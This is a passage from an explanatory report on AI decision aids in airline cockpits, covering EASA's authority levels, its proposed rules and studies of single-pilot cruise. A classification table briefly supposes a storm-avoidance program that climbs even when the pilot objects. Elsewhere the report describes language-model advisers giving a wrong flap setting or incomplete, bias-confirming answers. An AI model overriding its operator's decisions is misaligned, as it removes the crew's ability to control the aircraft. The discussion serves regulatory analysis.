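| Language model and LISA | Simulator | 23 volunteer pilots | The language model gave two pilots the wrong flap setting |
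| Stanford's iPad assistant | Simulator and real flight | 24 military pilots in the flight trial | Results not published as of January 2026 |
| Merlin Pilot | Real flight | Company test crews | No published comparison with pilots flying without it |
| Models as crew members | Text simulation | No human teammates | Failures in each type of teamwork |

Simulators let researchers study bad advice without harm to a pilot who follows it. But the pilots in these simulators flew alone, whereas an airliner has a second pilot who might notice the mistake. Conditions were more realistic on the actual flights, but those flights have so far produced little public evidence about how pilots respond to errors.

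### FL390 as a ranked list or a set of hints

In the storm example, suppose a program knows how uncertain the forecast is and ranks the three choices by expected cost. If it sets the penalty for too little clearance at 500 kg of fuel, the list is:

1. Climb to FL390 (335 kg)
2. Stay at FL350 (420 kg)
3. Go around (450 kg)

The list ranks staying at FL350, which has an 84% chance of too little clearance, above the detour. If the penalty is 1,000 kg, the detour moves from last place to first. A HAIKU-style assistant could let the captain make this change by putting comfort ahead of profit, but only if its designers let that choice affect the distance from the storm.

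Reasoning support would start earlier, when the storm first appears in the forecast. It would show the same three choices in a fixed order:

| Choice | Extra fuel | Chance of less than 4,000 feet of clearance | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at FL350 | 0 kg | 84% | Red |
| Climb to FL390 | 150 kg | 37% | Yellow |
| Go around | 450 kg | 0% | None |

By the time the alert came, the crew might already have a preferred choice and a reason for it. In the simulated medical emergency, this kind of preparation before a recommendation saved 82 seconds compared with a recommendation alone. The crew here has ten minutes, so the same saving would be more than a tenth of the available time.

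The designer would still influence the crew through the colored marks. This table uses yellow for a chance above 5% and red for one above 50%. If the designer also used red for any choice that burns more than 400 kg of extra fuel, the detour would look worse than FL390, much as a slightly wet runway made Berlin look worse than Hanover.

Either display could also leave out something important, such as other aircraft heading for the same end of the storm line, which could lead the controller to refuse or delay the detour. A crew that had thought about the whole situation before seeing a recommendation would be more likely to consider that traffic and ask the controller about both options early.

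A language model could fail less obviously, by giving a correct but incomplete answer. If the pilot asked whether FL390 was high enough, the model might reply that it is 5,000 feet above the forecast storm top. A pilot who already wanted to climb could take that as confirmation and never ask how far the forecast might be wrong. A program like LISA could add, without being asked, that the storm top may be several thousand feet higher than forecast.

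## European rules for AI in the cockpit and the study of single-pilot cruise

Before airlines can rely on AI assistants, regulators have to decide what evidence to require. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in which the requirements depend partly on how much authority the software has. It has also commissioned a study of a larger change, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests.

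### How EASA sorts AI by authority

EASA set out most of its scale in March 2024, in the second issue of a concept paper on machine learning (software that learns from data). The scale combines the four stages of a task, from gathering information to acting, with the authority left to the user (a pilot or controller, for example). EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. A paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities also includes a Level 0, for software that has no direct contact with the user.

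| Level | What the AI does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Not specified |
| 1A: augmentation | Helps the user gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B: assistance | Helps the user choose what to do | Full |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes some decisions and acts on them under the user's supervision | Partial |
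| 3A: safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, but the user can override it after an alert if safety requires | Limited |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None |

Software moves from 1A to 1B when it starts to support a decision. A program that predicts where a storm will be is at 1A, while one that offers courses of action is at 1B, even if it leaves some out or suggests only one for the pilot to accept or change.

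At Level 2 the software can act automatically, but the user must be able to intervene in every action. In cooperation (2A), the AI helps users reach their own goal, and the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. One of EASA's examples is an automatic landing that the pilot can abandon. In collaboration (2B), the person and the AI share a goal and can reassign tasks as the situation changes, so they need to communicate well. EASA describes a descent in which the AI manages the speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim.

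At Level 3 the user can no longer intervene in everything. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and can end one drone's flight after an alert.

Each system has one level, set by the most it can do. A planning tool that can fly a new route is at Level 2 even on a flight where the pilot only looks at its weather map. A developer who is unsure which of two levels applies should assume the higher one.

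### Classifying the storm adviser

If the program in the worked example uses machine learning to predict storm tops, its likely level depends on what it does with the prediction.

| Step on the authority ladder | What the program does | Likely EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| The machine informs | Shows the forecast storm top | 1A |
| The machine recommends | Displays "FL390" | 1B |
| The machine acts with consent | Requests the clearance and climbs once the pilot approves | 2A |
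| The machine acts unless vetoed | Does the same after a countdown | 2A or 2B |
| The machine acts with priority | Climbs even if the pilot objects | 3, but neither sublevel fits well |

The correct level for consent is debatable. EASA places automatic action at Level 2A even when the user made the decision, but a note in the same concept paper allows some automatic action at Level 1. A developer could therefore claim that a program that only carries out the pilot's choice belongs at Level 1B, although the rule for doubtful cases favours 2A.

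A program with a countdown is harder to classify. The pilot can still stop the climb, as 2A requires. But the program does not need the pilot's approval, so it has some authority by EASA's definition, which suggests 2B. It lacks other features of 2B, though, such as the ability to work out with the pilot who does what.

A program whose commands take priority does not qualify as Level 2. At Level 3A, the user can override the software only to a limited extent, and at 3B there is no user. A captain who is in the cockpit but cannot stop the climb fits neither description. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, describes 3B as AI that people cannot override. His description would put the program at 3B.

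The line between 1A and 1B matters most for catching errors, because Onnasch and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that the drawbacks of automation are most likely there. But 1B covers both a display that shows only "FL390" and one that also shows the alternatives and their risks. EASA addresses this difference through its requirements on explanation and human factors.

The 2024 scale also applies only to systems that contain a machine-learning model. MCAS followed fixed rules, so it would have had no level, even though pilots struggled to override it. A storm adviser that chose altitudes by conventional calculation would also fall outside the scale. Its designers could give it the same authority as a machine-learning program, and pilots could find it just as hard to check.

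### What the proposed rules would require

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA intends it to apply the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, to aviation. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* explains that the work builds on the 2024 concept paper, so that paper is a more detailed guide to what developers can expect.

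**Assurance** means evidence that the software works as intended. For ordinary software, engineers write requirements and check the program against them. A machine-learning model also depends on its training data, so developers would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data represent those conditions. A model trained only on storms over the United States, for example, might predict storms over the tropical Atlantic poorly. Developers would also have to monitor performance in service and keep records for investigators. The model could not keep learning in flight, and any retrained version would have to reach the aircraft through a controlled update.

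The concept paper defines **explanation** as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how the AI produced its result, with suitable detail and timing. Both depend on who needs the explanation. An engineer may need to know how the model works internally, while a pilot needs enough to check the recommended altitude. An explanation that arrived too late for the pilot to request a different altitude would be no use in flight, though it might help an accident investigator.

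**Human factors** covers who will use the system and what they can realistically do. Developers should list the users, their responsibilities and the training they will need, and describe what happens when the AI does not perform as expected. They should also involve user representatives from planning to certification and document how they did so. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists loss of skills among the risks to assess, and places over-reliance on AI under human factors.

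Level 2 requires an override, but EASA states in its 2026 paper that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. A developer who provides a "reject" button would therefore also need evidence that pilots can recognise when to press it. A good way to get it would be to give crews some wrong recommendations in a simulator, as Zhang and colleagues did with their diversion app.

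The concept paper also limits how critical an AI component can be. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two most demanding aviation software assurance levels, which generally apply where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. The limit's effectiveness depends on an accurate judgement of how serious a failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", one category below hazardous, so a machine-learning system with the same rating could have stayed within the limit.

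### Proposals, guidance and objections

NPA 2025-07 is not yet binding. The public had three months to comment, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, including air operations and pilot licensing. When EASA summarised its work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it listed the first proposal but not the second.

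EASA (2026) also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper on 3 June and invited comments until 12 August. This version adds Level 3 and more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or knowledge. EASA still called it a proposed issue in September.

EASA can apply its concept papers to products before any new rules take effect. In its 2023 roadmap, the agency reported that it was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design. More autonomous systems may take much longer to approve. Mitchell told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any system at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects the first approvals at 3B in 2050.

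The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, wants a stricter limit than EASA has proposed. It argues that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 2B gives AI such authority, because the user keeps only partial authority. The association also considers systems unsuitable if people cannot understand or trace how they reach a result. Keeping people as the only decision-makers would rule out a program that climbs unless the pilot objects, but it would not prevent a pilot from accepting a poor recommendation. The demand for understandable and traceable systems is more relevant to that problem.

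The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety mainly distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use, whereas the European approach sorts systems by the user's authority. The FAA plans to work within existing safety processes, move in small steps and draw on industry standards. It also advises against describing AI as if it were a person, so that responsibility stays clearly with people. A European developer has to state early on how authority is divided, while the FAA leaves more of that question to the review of each system.

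### One pilot at the controls

EU rules currently require two pilots on passenger jets. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA about an alternative called extended minimum-crew operations, in which a crew of two takes turns resting during the cruise, leaving one pilot alone at the controls for up to two and a half hours. EASA treats flying the whole trip with one pilot as a separate, later possibility.

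*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the manufacturers' case. Cockpits are already highly automated, and they argue that advanced systems, new procedures and training could make up for the absent pilot. The aircraft might fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres and emergency descents automatically, detect that the pilot was incapacitated, and stay stable until the other pilot took over. Airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights.

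In September 2024, researchers from the Dutch and German aerospace centres tested how nine two-pilot crews would cope with single-pilot cruise in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes two scenarios that each crew flew. In both, the copilot stayed at the controls while the captain left for a briefing room or coffee bar. The copilot could call the captain back at any time. The captain returned within a few minutes but was not supposed to help or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. This delay represented sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

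In the first scenario, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. The weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. In the second, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated, and another failed as the captain sat down again.

Afterwards the copilots rated their mental demand from 0 to 10. The table gives the median ratings.

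| Scenario | Until the captain was back on duty | With both pilots on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the medians. For the period before the captain was back on duty in the hydraulic scenario, two copilots rated the demand at 10 and two at 0. The ratings may also understate how hard working alone would be, because in six of the nine hydraulic runs the captain started helping before the 15 minutes were up. Several pilots called the fixed delay artificial, and captains found it difficult to sit and watch when they were responsible for the flight. Pilots also said the A350's automation had made the failures much easier to handle than they would have been on older aircraft.

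### Decisions made alone

Some copilots chose a diversion airport without waiting for the captain. In their summary, Rutten and colleagues count eight such decisions in the 18 runs and say that crews later corrected four, but they describe only six decisions and two corrections in their accounts of the two scenarios. In the clearest mistake, a copilot chose Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He recognised the error when he explained his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead.

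A captain in another crew also chose Lisbon at first after missing a notice about the airport, so having a second pilot did not prevent the mistake. That crew changed its plan too. The experiment had no group in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout, so it cannot show whether pilots make more mistakes alone, but it does show how explaining a decision to someone else can expose an error before it matters.

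The copilots also had to decide when to call the captain. In the medical scenario, four called early and five waited until the doctor recommended landing as soon as possible. The pilots thought experienced colleagues tend to wait longer, and many mentioned pressure not to wake a captain without good reason. An automated system could cause the same delay if its designers made calling for help a last resort.

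Nobody in this experiment had been asleep, but a second experiment, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue and sleep inertia. In the final report, Rutten and colleagues say that 80% of those crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and that several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just interrupted a rest period. But the experiment had few participants, and the resting pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started.

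A storm could leave even less time for help to arrive. The final report suggests that a lone pilot could fly a routine detour, or one agreed before the rest period, but might have to call the other pilot for a more complex decision. In the worked example, the crew has about ten minutes to request a climb, so a pilot woken when the software detected the storm would still be recovering when that time ran out. To have the colleague's help by then, the lone pilot would need to call when the storm line was about 185 nautical miles away:

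72.5 + (15 × 7.5) = 185

In this example, the climb must be requested at least 72.5 nautical miles from the storm, and the aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles a minute. Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, so allowing for it would mean waking the resting pilot about 335 nautical miles from the storm. At that range the storm might not be on the aircraft's radar. The pilots could reduce the problem by agreeing on a detour and on when to call before the rest period, but that would not help with a storm that grew unexpectedly.

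### Why equivalent safety remains unproven

Rutten and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody can currently show that single-pilot cruise is as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit. EASA reached the same conclusion for current cockpit designs, within the limits of the research.

This is not a finding that the arrangement is unsafe. Nine crews are too few to estimate how often accidents would happen. The manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of some of the systems meant to replace the second pilot, so the researchers could not assess how well they would work. EASA requires evidence that a new way of operating is at least as safe as the current one, so a lack of evidence is enough to stop it.

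However, the researchers found specific gaps. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, and Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Cabin crew could check on the pilot, but they might not notice between visits that the pilot had fallen asleep, and some cargo flights have no cabin crew. Software could cross-check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. Toilet breaks also had no good solution, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between breaks on average, which is shorter than the longest period a pilot would spend alone.

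Pilots' unions oppose single-pilot cruise because a second pilot can catch mistakes, share the work in an emergency and take over if the other becomes ill. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but almost all the pilots in the A350 experiment were also concerned about losing cross-checks. They also worried that if regulators allowed longer flights because pilots could rest on board, interrupting a rest period might mean that the flight could not legally reach its destination. The pilot on duty would then have a strong reason not to ask for help, and better technology would not remove this problem. Rutten and colleagues expected little financial benefit unless regulators relaxed the limits on duty time, which could also make single-pilot cruise riskier.

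Several pilots wanted software that would suggest a diversion airport as a second opinion. The suggestion would be a second opinion only if the pilot had already formed their own. Otherwise it could lead the pilot to a poor choice, as recommendations did in Zhang's experiment. A program that checked the pilot's own choice might have warned that Lisbon was closed without recommending another airport.

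Such an adviser would be at Level 1B with either one pilot or two, because its authority would be the same. But a lone pilot would depend on it more, so its mistakes would be more dangerous. In its 2026 paper, EASA says the evidence it asks for should reflect how much people rely on the AI as well as the safety risk. By that principle, approval for use with two pilots should not automatically extend to use with one.

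EASA thinks a future "smart cockpit" might allow new crew arrangements. It would need to reduce the pilot's workload, monitor the crew's performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and protect against security threats. EASA first wants evidence that these technologies are beneficial on normal two-pilot flights, and has focused its rulemaking on that. Keeping two pilots protects passengers during the trials, but the second pilot may also correct the system's errors before anyone records them. To learn how the system would perform with one pilot, airlines would have to track how often the second pilot noticed something that both the system and the other pilot had missed.
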